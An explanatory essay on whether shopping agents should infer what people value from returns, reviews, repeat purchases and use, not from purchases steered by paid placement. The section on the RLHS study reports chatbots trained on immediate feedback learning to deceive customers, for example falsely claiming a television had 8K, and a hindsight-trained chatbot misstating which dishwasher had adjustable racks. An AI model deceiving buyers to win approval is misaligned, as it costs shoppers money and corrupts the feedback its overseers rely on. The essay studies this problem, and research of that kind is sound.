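# Returns, reviews, repeat purchases, complaints and use as evidence of what a shopper values

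## Shopping agents, steering and the records a purchase leaves

A shopping agent is an AI system that recommends or buys products on a person's behalf. To do that well, it needs some idea of what the person values. Few people write this down, so the agent has to infer most of it from past purchases. But online shops arrange their pages partly to suit the sellers who pay them, so a purchase may reflect how the page was arranged as well as what the buyer values. One proposal is to give more weight to whether the buyer later returned the item, praised it, complained about it, bought it again or used it. It is unsettled how far an agent can rely on this evidence, partly because most purchases leave very little of it.

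### One pair of headphones

Ruth, an invented shopper, wants wireless headphones for a noisy commute. She searches a large marketplace, and the first result is a $140 pair whose maker paid for the slot, as a small grey label discloses. She glances at the star average and buys them. The headphones arrive two days later and pinch slightly after an hour of wear. In the second week she ignores an email from the marketplace asking for a review. She thinks about returning the headphones, but she has thrown away the box, and the thirty-day window closes. After that she wears them on the train, for about forty minutes on most working days according to the companion app. Fourteen months later the battery fades, and she buys a different brand from a different shop.

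The paid slot is an example of steering, which means influencing a choice through ranking, defaults, paid placement, hidden fees or persuasion that serves someone other than the shopper. A ranking that put the same pair first because it suited Ruth best would influence her just as much but would not be steering, and the two pages could look identical to her.

A post-purchase outcome is anything recorded after the sale that bears on how the purchase turned out. A return here always means sending an item back for a refund or exchange. Ruth's headphones led to no return, review or complaint, but the records show fourteen months of use and then a replacement from a different brand. The original order shows only that she bought them. An agent that also had the app data and the second order could tell that she wore them in short stretches and didn't want the same kind again, though it would still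 have to guess that they pinched.

All of this is part of Ruth's own outcomes, the record of what her purchases led to. The records of everyone who bought the same headphones are pooled outcomes. If one buyer in six returns the pair because it pinches, that is good evidence about the headphones but only indirect evidence about Ruth, because her head may be narrower than most. Her own outcomes are direct evidence about her, but there are few of them because she buys headphones only every year or two.

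### Why the purchase history misleads

Economists often model a choice by giving each option a score, with higher-scoring options more likely to be chosen. In the usual version, the logit model, the probability of choosing option *i* is proportional to exp(*v* + *b*), where *v* is how well the option suits the shopper and *b* is the effect of its position on the page. An agent that looks only at purchases and assumes they reflect taste estimates *v* + *b* but treats the result as *v*.

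Suppose, for illustration, that shoppers like Ruth would choose the sponsored pair of headphones 30% of the time if they saw it and another pair on equal terms. Those are odds of 3 to 7. If the top slot multiplies those odds by four, they become 12 to 7, and 63% of these shoppers buy the sponsored pair. An agent that learns from their orders will conclude that most of them prefer it, though 70% would have chosen the other pair on equal terms. A larger sample would only make the agent more confident in the wrong figure. To correct it, the agent would need to know which slots sellers had paid for, what else was on the page and how much the placement raised the odds, none of which is in an order confirmation.

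The mistake also spreads beyond the one product. If sellers with high margins tend to win the top slots, a steered history leans towards expensive goods, and the agent may decide that Ruth doesn't mind high prices. A fee that appears at the last step of checkout has a similar effect, because the history shows her paying a total that she never compared with anything. The agent then recommends more products of the same kind, she accepts some of them because they are in front of her, and the agent treats each acceptance as further confirmation. After a few rounds, the effect of the advertisement looks like a settled taste and continues without further payment from the seller. The sponsored headphones may still have been the best pair on the page for Ruth, but her purchase is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

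### Who holds the records

The five kinds of outcome differ a good deal in when they appear and in how often a purchase produces them. The frequencies below are rough, and they vary so much between categories of goods that a single percentage would mislead.

| Signal | When it arrives | Who produces it | How often it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Days to weeks after delivery, within the return window | The shopper starts it, the retailer logs it | A minority of orders; common for clothing, rare for groceries |
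| Review | Usually within weeks, often after a request | The shopper | A small share of purchases |
| Complaint | At any time, mostly around delivery or the first fault | The shopper, to a seller, a bank or the agent | Rare |
| Repeat purchase | Weeks later for consumables, years later for durable goods | The shopper, or a subscription that renews by itself | Common for consumables, scarce for durable goods |
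| Use | From the first day on | The product or its app, or the shopper's own account of it | Nearly every purchase has some use or disuse, but few products log it |

Different parties hold these records. The retailer has Ruth's order. If she had returned the headphones, it would also have the return, the reason she picked from a menu and any chat with customer service. The marketplace, which may also be the seller, holds the reviews and can compare outcomes for everyone who bought the same model. Her card company has the amount, the merchant's name and any refund or disputed charge, but usually not the product. The headphone maker has her listening hours, if she agreed to share them. Her inbox has order confirmations, delivery notices, refund emails and the review request, but every shop formats these differently and none of them are about how she uses the headphones.

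A retailer's own assistant can draw on the retailer's records directly. Walmart has one called Sparky, whose use has grown by about 129% in 2026, according to a Walmart executive in The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?*. In principle, such an assistant has access to Ruth's whole history at that shop and to the return rate of every product sold there, a pooled outcome that outsiders seldom get. It has no record of what she buys elsewhere. The records of the marketplace that sold the headphones show that Ruth kept them and never complained. The marketplace's owner also sells the paid slots, which gives it its own reasons to recommend one pair over another.

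An independent agent, by contrast, can follow Ruth from shop to shop if she lets it go through her inbox, card statements and app data, but it sees pooled outcomes mostly as published reviews and star averages. Retailers can also block it. The Indian Express article *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, shortly after its release, citing privacy and security, while promoting its own agent, Alexa.

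An agent doesn't learn how a purchase turned out by paying for it, either. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes how the company began to let its agents pay for things in November 2026, at first for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro and with a security check for every purchase. Each approval creates a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy, while merchants keep control of returns and customer service, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. The user's choice is therefore recorded precisely, but most of the information about what happens after the purchase is stored elsewhere.

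### What the protocols carry

Two open standards could close part of this gap by letting a merchant's system send an agent updates on what happened to an order. Stripe, OpenAI and Meta built one of them, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* dates its latest specification 17 April 2026 and lists webhooks (automatic messages from one company's server to another's) for order confirmation, shipping, delivery and refunds. Magebit's *acp-php-spec*, a third-party developer package last updated on 13 November, still targets that version.

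The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* defines two events, one for a new order and one for a change to an existing order. An order can be marked as created, under manual review, confirmed, cancelled, shipped or fulfilled, but not as returned. A refund has two fields, the amount and the method, which is either store credit or the original means of payment. Suppose Ruth had ordered the headphones with a $20 cable and later got $20 back. The agent could not tell from the refund entry whether she had returned the cable or the seller was compensating her for a late delivery. The same documentation lists "adjustments" among the optional parts of an order without defining them, so merchants may be able to send more information.

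Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) provides more detail. In the version of 25 August 2026, UCP's *Order Capability* gives each order a list of adjustments, which are events such as a refund, return, credit, price adjustment, dispute or cancellation. Each adjustment has a date and a status, and can identify the items and quantities affected. In one sample order of three pairs of running shoes, one pair is refunded two days after delivery with the note "Defective item".

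That note is the closest thing to a reason for a return, and it is optional free text. The specification's other example, "Customer requested", would add almost nothing to what an agent already knew. In theory, a merchant could give more detail in the adjustment's type, for which UCP allows any value. But *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)*, Google's guide for merchants, warns that Google rejects any update whose adjustment type is not one of the six just listed, so an update with a type such as "did not fit" would be rejected.

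UCP's order record has no field for reviews or product use, and no place for complaints that don't lead to a dispute or refund. An agent can detect repeat purchases only by matching orders. The record also has no field for the product's position on the page or the alternatives shown beside it. It can include an optional "attribution" entry carried over from checkout, and a separate part of the standard governs what that entry contains. Merchants may choose to omit or redact optional fields.

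Limited access to orders further narrows the evidence an agent can use. Under UCP, a platform can use its own credentials to read the orders it placed itself. With the buyer's authorisation, it can read all the buyer's orders at a given merchant, whichever platform placed them. But the retrieval operation takes the number of a single order, so an agent that wanted Ruth's history would first have to find her order numbers, perhaps in her email. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has built tools on UCP that offer only the first kind of access. Shopify's *Order webhooks* describes updates on refunds, returns and exchanges for orders placed through the agent, and its *Order MCP*, which documents a server that agents can query, is limited to the same orders. Through these channels, an agent that Ruth started using tomorrow would learn how its own purchases turned out but nothing about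 the headphones. At first, all its evidence of her tastes would come from products it had helped to choose.

### How far people use AI to shop

Surveys from the autumn of 2026 give very different figures for how many Americans shop with AI. The National Retail Federation, the US retailers' trade body, and Prosper Insights & Analytics polled 7,956 adults in early November and found that 59% of holiday shoppers planned to use AI tools over the Thanksgiving weekend, according to NDTV Profit's *Cyber Monday*. Goldman Sachs found a similar share, 58%, up from 51% in 2025, The Business Times reported. But in a Bank of America survey, 72% did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, up from 49% the year before. The bank worded the question the same way both times, so wording doesn't explain the jump. Sataua (2026), in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, notes that the survey measured only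 intentions and that the bank has no data on what shoppers later did.

Questions about past behaviour give more reliable answers. PYMNTS, a payments research and news firm, surveyed 2,191 US consumers in August. About 26% had used AI to discover products at least once in the preceding year, and 23% treated it as their main starting point for researching retail purchases. A quarter of consumers is probably the safer estimate, at least for the months before the holidays.

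Shoppers are much less willing to use an agent when it has more authority. In an Accenture survey of 4,048 US consumers, summarised in ConsumerAffairs' *Nearly 3 in 10 shoppers trust AI more than themselves*, 73% were open to working with a shopping agent and 58% would let one complete tasks for them, but only 22% would let it decide what to buy and 8% would let it buy independently. IT-Online reported a similar result from a small January survey of 322 people by the research firm Gartner. At most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, and that was for low-stakes goods such as household supplies.

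Visits to US retail sites from AI services rose by 91% on Cyber Monday compared with a year earlier, and these visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). But the analytics firm Quantum Metric found that over the five days before, 3.01% of AI-referred visits led to a purchase, against 3.82% of all retail visits. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026), which compares the two, adds that Adobe gives no figure for AI's share of all visits and counts only people who clicked a link, so its data don't show how often an AI system handled the whole purchase. That was probably rare. DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, as The Indian Express noted, and OpenAI's first attempt at buying inside ChatGPT, Instant Checkout, lasted only briefly after its launch in autumn 2025, according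 to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). For now, the outcomes that an agent might learn from come overwhelmingly from purchases that people made themselves, on pages built to steer them.

The August survey by PYMNTS also asked where an autonomous assistant should buy an item if the price, shipping and return terms were identical everywhere. A large online marketplace was the most common choice, at 40.2%. Another 21.8% chose department stores and large retailers, 16.1% chose brands' own websites, and 21.8% would let the assistant decide. People with a preference cited reliable returns, selection and habit, even though the question had made the terms equal. Most respondents did not choose the marketplace in this hypothetical case, but 59.7% of those who reported a recent AI-assisted purchase had completed it on Amazon. If agents follow the same pattern,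 Amazon, which has already blocked a rival's agent, will hold the records of how many of their purchases turned out.

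## The case for trusting outcomes over the initial choice

Ruth had never worn the headphones when she ordered them. She predicted how they would sound and feel from their average star rating, some photographs and their place at the top of the page. Steering influences predictions like this one. A paid slot can make a product look more popular or more relevant than it is, and a fee that appears only at checkout makes it look cheaper. Once the headphones arrive, Ruth can test her prediction by wearing them, and what the maker paid for the slot doesn't affect whether the headband pinches. What she does with them from then on should therefore depend less on the page than her order did, and an agent should learn more from it about what suits her.

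The argument leaves open how much less. Ruth may still think well of the headphones because the page put them first, and her later behaviour may be hard to interpret for reasons unrelated to the page, such as having thrown away the box. Some steering also works without changing what anyone expects of a product. A pre-ticked subscription signs up people who made no prediction about it, and a paid slot can hide a better pair without raising expectations of the pair at the top.

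### Decision utility and experienced utility

The idea that people may not enjoy what they choose predates online shopping. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, and economists infer it from what people choose. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through, which is roughly what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. If people always predicted their experiences correctly and chose the best one, an observer could infer experienced utility from their choices alone.

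The first example is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other shocks him when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten, and he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. His choices suggest that he is indifferent between them, but the gasp is good evidence that he isn't. For a shopping agent, the equivalent of the gasp is a post-purchase outcome.

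People with normal memories make milder versions of the same mistake. In two experiments by Kahneman and a colleague, people repeatedly had the same kind of food or music for a week, and they couldn't predict whether they would grow to like it more or less. So a purchase can be a poor guide to experience even when no seller has steered it, and steering adds to the error.

But the outcomes an agent can observe also differ from experienced utility, because people review products from memory and rely largely on memory when deciding whether to buy again. Kahneman and colleagues call utility judged in this way "remembered utility" and describe an experiment in which it misled people. Thirty-two people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had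 to repeat one of the trials, 69% chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. They judged the trials mostly by the worst moment and the end, and very little by how long the discomfort lasted. If shoppers remember products in the same way, headphones that pinched a little every day for a year could get a better review than a comfortable pair that failed in its last week. That is a guess, since the experiments covered only short episodes that people endured or watched.

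The paper also limits its claim to cases where a separate value judgement makes experienced utility the right standard. Someone who buys fair-trade coffee may enjoy it slightly less than her usual brand and still have bought what she values. An agent that went by her enjoyment would switch her back. The paper does not treat bad predictions as grounds for overruling people. It rejects the claim that people should be left alone because they know what is good for them, but holds that freedom and the risk of abused power are better reasons for leaving them alone.

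### A model with two signals

The purchase history in the logit example mixed *v*, how well a product suits the shopper, with *b*, the effect of its position on the page. Let *b* now stand for the effect of steering of any kind. An agent then has two signals of the same *v*:

choice signal = *v* + *b* + *e*

outcome signal = *v* + *kb* + *u*

Here *k* is the carry-over, the share of steering's effect on the choice that persists in how the shopper later judges or uses the item. The terms *e* and *u* are noise, everything else that affects the signals, such as Ruth's hurry at checkout (*e*) and the missing box (*u*). The model treats *e* and *u* as unrelated to each other, to the steering and to *v*.

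Suppose, for illustration, that steering has a variance of 1, the noise in the choice has a variance of 0.25, and the carry-over is 0.3. The error variance of the choice signal as a measure of *v* is then 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. In the outcome signal, steering contributes only 0.3² × 1 = 0.09. If the outcome noise has a variance of 0.64, the total is 0.73, so the outcome is the better guide.

The agent doesn't have to pick one signal, because it can take a weighted average. Both signals contain some of the same steering, so their errors have a covariance, which here is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The weight on the outcome that makes the combined error smallest is

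(1.25 − 0.3) / (1.25 + 0.73 − 2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.69,

which leaves 0.31 for the choice. The average has an error variance of about 0.60, lower than that of either signal alone. So even in a case that favours outcomes, the agent would lose accuracy by throwing the purchase history away.

If the outcome noise rises to 1.44 and nothing else changes, the outcome contains no more steering than before, but its error variance is now 1.53, against 1.25 for the choice, and its best weight falls to about 0.44. An outcome can therefore be much less contaminated than a choice and still be less accurate. With this much noise, it would be less accurate even if the carry-over were zero, because 1.44 alone exceeds 1.25.

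The comparison changes over many purchases. Suppose the agent wants to learn something lasting about Ruth, such as how much she will pay for comfort, and steering shifts every purchase in the same direction by the same amount. Averaging over *n* purchases divides the noise variance by *n* but leaves that shift unchanged. The table uses the higher outcome noise, 1.44.

| Purchases averaged | Error variance of choices | Error variance of outcomes |
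|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.250 | 1.530 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 0.810 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 0.234 |
| 100 | 1.003 | 0.104 |

Outcomes are better evidence of what Ruth values from the second purchase on. Their error approaches 0.09 as she buys more, while the error from her choices never falls below 1. This depends on the steering being constant. If it pushed Ruth towards expensive goods one week and cheap ones the next, at random, its effect would average out like any other noise, and her choices would remain the better evidence. The case for outcomes is therefore strongest where the same kind of seller keeps winning the top slots.

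From the seventh purchase on, the best weight on the outcomes in this example is greater than one, and the weight on the choices is negative. This is because, if Ruth keeps ordering products that she then likes less than her orders implied, the gap measures the steering, and the agent can use it to subtract the steering that remains in the outcomes. Without noise, (outcome − *k* × choice) / (1 − *k*) equals *v* exactly. But the agent would have to know *k*, which no order record contains.

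It would also need enough purchases, and at her pace Ruth would take at least a decade to buy ten pairs of headphones. An agent can average sooner only by looking for tastes that show up across different products, or by falling back on pooled outcomes.

### Feedback before and after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the argument on chatbots that advise shoppers. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. People usually give this immediate feedback as soon as they have read an answer, before anyone has acted on any advice it contains.

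Immediate feedback reflects what the paper calls foresight value, which is the utility users expect given their beliefs at the end of the conversation, some of which came from the chatbot. Hindsight value is the expected utility for the same user with the same preferences, calculated from an estimate of the facts that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and buying a particular model is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. After a glowing description, she is 90% sure that it does, so the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the real chance is 20%, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value by exaggerating, without improving the hindsight value.

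Letting people live with bad purchases to train a chatbot would be slow and hard to justify, so the researchers developed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which simulates the consequences. A language model serves as a "world model" and predicts what would happen after the customer's decision, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving feedback. The world model can be wrong, but as long as its prediction doesn't depend on the sales talk, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer.

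The paper also proves that the feedback gets closer to the ideal as the evaluator sees more of the future. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, and the evaluator sees *N* steps, the error in comparing two pieces of advice is at most γ^(*N*+1) / (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards in one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, total utility can range from 0 to 10, and the bound is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. A short return window has a similar limitation, since Ruth's battery faded about a year after her window had closed. The proof assumes that evaluators judge what they see by their own underlying preferences, whatever the chatbot told them earlier, which means a carry-over of zero in the two-signal model.

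### The simulated marketplace

The shopping experiment covered ten kinds of product, including televisions, laptops and refrigerators. In each round, a customer considered three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had the full list of features, some marked "not specified", but the customer could learn about them only by asking. The customer had one absolute requirement and in some rounds also wanted the lowest price. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcomes. The researchers trained two smaller models as sales chatbots on 10,000 of its comparisons for each task.

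Each round's score, called true utility, was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any option that met the requirement, divided by the price the customer paid. In one round, two televisions had the required 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the first would score 1 and buying the second 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that a third television, at $1,010, also had 8K, although the information given to the chatbot didn't specify that set's resolution. The customer bought the third television.

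This kind of exaggeration became typical. After training on immediate feedback, one chatbot, Llama-2-7B, reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. When the evaluator learned whether the purchase met the requirement before giving feedback, satisfaction after training was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much weaker model simulated the outcomes, which supports the claim that the world model needn't be very accurate.

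Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people from an online research panel and assigned half to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained on hindsight. Each person got a requirement, questioned the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used those choices to calculate the regret rate.

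| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Judged by immediate ratings alone, the two chatbots would have seemed equally good. But these ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47), while they did correlate with it for the chatbot trained on hindsight (p = 0.0005). First impressions can evidently be useful evidence when the adviser is honest, so an agent has more reason to discount the choices Ruth makes on misleading pages.

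### What the marketplace left out

The experiment is good evidence that immediate approval can reward bad advice, but weaker evidence that real outcomes reveal what people value, because the researchers decided what each participant valued. Ruth may not have known how much she cared about comfort over an hour until the headphones began to pinch. Buyers also learned at the end whether the item met the requirement, which was the main component of the utility score, so some agreement between hindsight ratings and true utility was almost inevitable.

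Participants also didn't receive a television. The outcome was a message on a screen minutes after the chatbot's claim, and when the claim was false, the message contradicted it. That left little room for the claim's influence to carry over into later judgments. A real owner who has heard that a picture is superb may go on seeing it that way for months, with no message to correct her. Returning the item took no effort, so the regret rate includes people who would have kept a disappointing product in real life to avoid the trouble. Every participant also gave a second rating, which few real buyers do.

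In one failure in the simulated marketplace, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the outcome gave the customer no cause for complaint, and they never found out that the same feature was available for $180 less. The purchase scores 0.81 by the paper's formula, so the customer still got most of the utility, but feedback on the purchased item alone could not expose the lie. The researchers also tried an "oracle" version of hindsight with full information, which no ordinary buyer has.

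*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret in the fuller sense as the loss a person suffers when the chosen option turns out worse than one she passed over. Ruth's outcomes can show that her headphones were tolerable, but they can't show this kind of regret because they contain nothing about the pair in the second slot.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the second rating in everyday life rather than in a simulation. When someone asks a chatbot about a subject such as shopping or travel, their browser extension, BITE, asks the person to rate the conversation on six qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness. When it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation in the person's email, it asks whether the rating still holds. Eight people used it for two weeks, and 71 of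 their 182 conversations led to a follow-up. Trust changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, and participants attributed this to checking other sources and looking at the options again.

That result is only suggestive, because the study had eight participants and six qualities to rate. A confirmation email doesn't prove that someone followed the chatbot's advice, and people were re-rating the advice, not a product they had used for some time. But the study involved real decisions, and even with software monitoring for a suitable moment to ask, 61% of the conversations had no second rating.

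Ordinary training practice seems to have changed little. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) says that the dominant methods still rely heavily on real-time judgements of single responses and ignore delayed or cumulative effects. It adds that anyone who trains for the longer term has to say whose welfare counts and over what period. The period matters a great deal for Ruth's headphones, because she had noticed the pinching after a week but was still wearing them to work after a year.

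### Does a returned purchase count as a preference?

Researchers who build recommender systems, the software that ranks products for each visitor to a site, found the same problem in their training data. *Using the Context of User Feedback in Recommender Systems* (2016) starts from the hypothesis that purchases represent "fully positive user preference" and treats them as equivalent to explicit ratings. Under that rule, Ruth's headphones count as a full success as soon as she pays.

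Later work treats some purchases as mistakes in the data. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020) compares two ways of training the same recommender, one on every interaction and the other without "false positives", such as items the user later rated below 3 out of 5. *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021) repeats the comparison and applies the rule explicitly to purchases. In both, including the false positives made the recommendations worse. But the test is partly circular, because the researchers also removed the badly rated items from the set they used to measure success, which gave a system trained only on well-rated items an advantage at finding more of them. The results show that purchases and later ratings contain different information, but not which is closer to what people value.

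In *Are We Solving a Well-Defined Problem?*, Sun (2025) asks whether a purchase that ends in a return should count as a valid interaction. The order indicates some interest, but the return suggests that something went wrong, and a system that ignores returns may keep recommending similar items. Sun suggests recording kept and returned purchases differently. That seems better than deleting returned orders, because an order for headphones is probably still evidence that the shopper wants headphones, even if she sends that pair back.

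Yet Sun also gives one of the better arguments for the opposite view, that the choice can be more reliable than the later verdict. A traveller compares ten hotels on location, price and reviews, then books one. The rating she leaves months later may reflect a gap between what she expected and what she got, or the effort of booking, as much as her tastes. She would probably weigh location and price the same way on her next trip. In the two-signal model, this means that the outcome noise *u* is large and the steering *b* is small, which may well be true for a careful buyer on an honest page. The argument is less convincing if hotels paid for their places in the list. Sun also accepts that some choices are uninformed. Someone buying a first robot vacuum may not understand the specifications until they have used it at home for a while, so the outcome deserves more weight in that case.

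### When the argument holds

Carry-over has to be low. In the example with outcome noise of 0.64, the outcome of a single purchase is more accurate than the choice if carry-over is below about 0.78. At 1, the outcome contains all of the original push, and no number of purchases will separate that push from taste. The argument doesn't determine the real figure, which may differ between a paid slot, which Ruth forgets, and a persuasive description, which she may remember every time she puts the headphones on.

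The outcomes also have to be recorded. The two-signal model includes an outcome for every purchase, but an agent that tracks Ruth's purchases will find some with no recorded outcome, and those with one may differ from the rest. If mostly delighted and furious buyers write reviews, averaging more reviews reduces the noise but not the selection bias.

Finally, the party being judged must not control the outcome. Hindsight training worked because the chatbot's sales talk couldn't affect the simulated consequences. Retailers, however, can influence their own return rates. A retailer that makes returns slow and tiresome will get fewer of them without improving its products, and an agent that took low return rates as a sign of satisfied customers would send Ruth to that retailer.

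## How far steering carries over into satisfaction

If a high price or a flattering description changes how the headphones sound to Ruth, her praise partly reflects the seller's influence, and the carry-over in the two-signal model is well above zero. Researchers have tested this with wine, energy drinks, jam and event tickets. Their results vary considerably, probably because carry-over depends on how easily buyers can judge a product for themselves.

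### Prices and brands that change the experience

*Placebo Effects of Marketing Actions* (Shiv, Carmon and Ariely, 2005) reports three experiments with products such as an energy drink that supposedly sharpens the mind. People who bought the drink at a discount solved fewer puzzles than people who paid full price. The researchers call this a placebo effect, because the low price lowered people's expectations, which in turn lowered their performance. This is harder for an agent to deal with than a biased review, because the drink really did less for the discount buyers, and even an honest report from them would understate what the drink can do.

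The effect may be fragile, though. Rao (2005), in *The Quality of Price as a Quality Cue*, a commentary on the experiments, notes that it disappeared when the researchers subtly alerted participants that price might be influencing them. Advertising copy produced a similar effect without any change in price.

In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains while they tasted the same wine, labelled $5 or $10 on some occasions and $45 or $90 on others. People said they enjoyed the wine more at the higher price, and activity rose in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region associated with how pleasant an experience feels. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* mentions the objection that people may claim to enjoy expensive things to appear to have expensive tastes. The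 scans make that less likely to be the whole explanation.

A 2017 replication, *How context alters value*, added a blind tasting a week later. Without a price, the wines got an average pleasantness rating of 5.03. With a €3 label the rating fell to 4.19, and with an €18 label it was 5.21, which is too close to the blind rating to count as a clear increase. Most of the difference between the two labels therefore came from the cheap one making the wine taste worse. Whether people had to pay for what they drank made no detectable difference. If this holds for other goods, when an agent finds Ruth a bargain, she may rate it lower than it deserves.

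Price's effect on how people experience a product may not hold for goods other than wine. *Pricey therefore good* reports six studies, with 2,842 participants in total, that used larger samples than earlier work and products that researchers had seldom tested. Higher prices raised expectations in all six, but had no consistent effect on how good people found the product once they had experienced it. However, Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment in a more natural setting and reached the conclusion in their title, *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*. The effect on expectations therefore looks solid, while the effect on experience may be limited to certain products, including wine.

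Brand names can have the same effect as prices. Amar, Ariely and Ofir (2011), in *Brand Names Act Like Marketing Placebos*, asked people facing a glaring light to read printed words as fast and accurately as they could, and paid them according to how well they did. People whose sunglasses carried a Ray-Ban tag read faster and made fewer errors than people whose identical pair carried the tag of Mango, a less prestigious brand. Brand had a similar effect on how well people blocked out noise with earmuffs, a case close to that of Ruth's headphones. Ethical labels may have this effect too, since participants in *Effects of social sustainability signaling on neural valuation signals* found the same chocolate more pleasant when it had a Fair Trade label.

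If an expensive label makes a wine more enjoyable, the extra enjoyment is real, and anyone who measures welfare by experience has to count it. Rao asks whether objective quality matters if expectations can make up for some of its absence. But an agent studies the last bottle to choose the next one. If it credits the wine with pleasure that came from the label, it may buy the same wine elsewhere without the label and find that the pleasure is gone. Or it may keep paying $45 for something that Ruth would enjoy just as much at $20 if nobody told her the price.

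Most of these studies also end within minutes, so a study of people tasting wine in a scanner is a poor guide to what Ruth thought of her headphones after wearing them for fourteen months. Vanhouche and van Osselaer (2009) point out that research on misleading cues has concentrated on judgements made before people try a product. They examine judgements made well afterwards, such as when people buy again. They read the earlier literature as mostly suggesting that the bias continues.

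### Liking what one has chosen

Steering could also carry over into satisfaction without changing anyone's expectations, if people come to like whatever they have picked. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let them choose one of two to keep, and then asked for new ratings. The women rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about having turned down something good, so they talk themselves into a clearer preference. If that is right, a paid slot that gets Ruth to choose one pair of headphones also gets her to like that pair a little more.

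Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this design can produce the same pattern when nobody's liking changes. Suppose Ruth rates two pairs of headphones 6 out of 10. Ratings are noisy, and if she rated each pair many times, the first would average 6.5 and the second 5.5. When she has to choose, she will probably take the first pair. When she rates them again, the ratings will tend towards 6.5 and 5.5, a gap of about one point. That gap reflects a preference she had before she chose, though it looks like an effect of the choice.

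The remedy is to add a second group who rate the products twice before choosing. Any gap between their two ratings must come from preferences they already had, because they haven't chosen anything yet. Subtracting that gap from the one in the ordinary group gives the effect of choosing. In a 2021 meta-analysis of experiments that dealt with the problem, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman still found a moderate effect. So choosing seems to change liking, though by less than the older experiments implied.

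An agent that uses outcomes as evidence can give buyers' praise too much weight or too little. Some of the praise may come from having bought the item. But much of it may come from people's tendency to buy things that suit them, in which case discounting it ignores good evidence. Ratings of purchased items alone can't separate these explanations, because every rating comes after a choice.

### Two jars of jam

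People will even defend a choice they didn't make. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, set up a tasting stand in a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, and posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea. Each of 180 shoppers tasted two jams and smelled two teas, rated every sample, and said which of each pair they preferred. Then they sampled the preferred one again and explained why they liked it better.

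The containers had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle. For either the jam or the tea, one experimenter quietly turned both containers over while the other talked to the shopper, so the second taste came from the sample the shopper had just rejected.

| How the shopper noticed | Jam | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Objected at once | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Claimed at the end to have noticed | 6.2% | 6.9% |
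| Only said that the sample seemed different (stronger, sweeter) | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| Total | 33.3% | 32.2% |

The "total" is generous because it includes people who didn't say they had noticed until the researchers explained the trick. Even so, shoppers missed more than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Those who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as people who had received the right sample, and they found the two samples just as easy to tell apart. Promising shoppers the chosen product as a gift didn't make them notice more swaps, and for tea they noticed fewer (19.6% with the gift, 46.3% without).

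Hall and some of the same colleagues had earlier found a similar result with photographs of faces, where people noticed at most 26% of the swaps. Both experiments come from the same group, so they are less reassuring than an independent replication would be.

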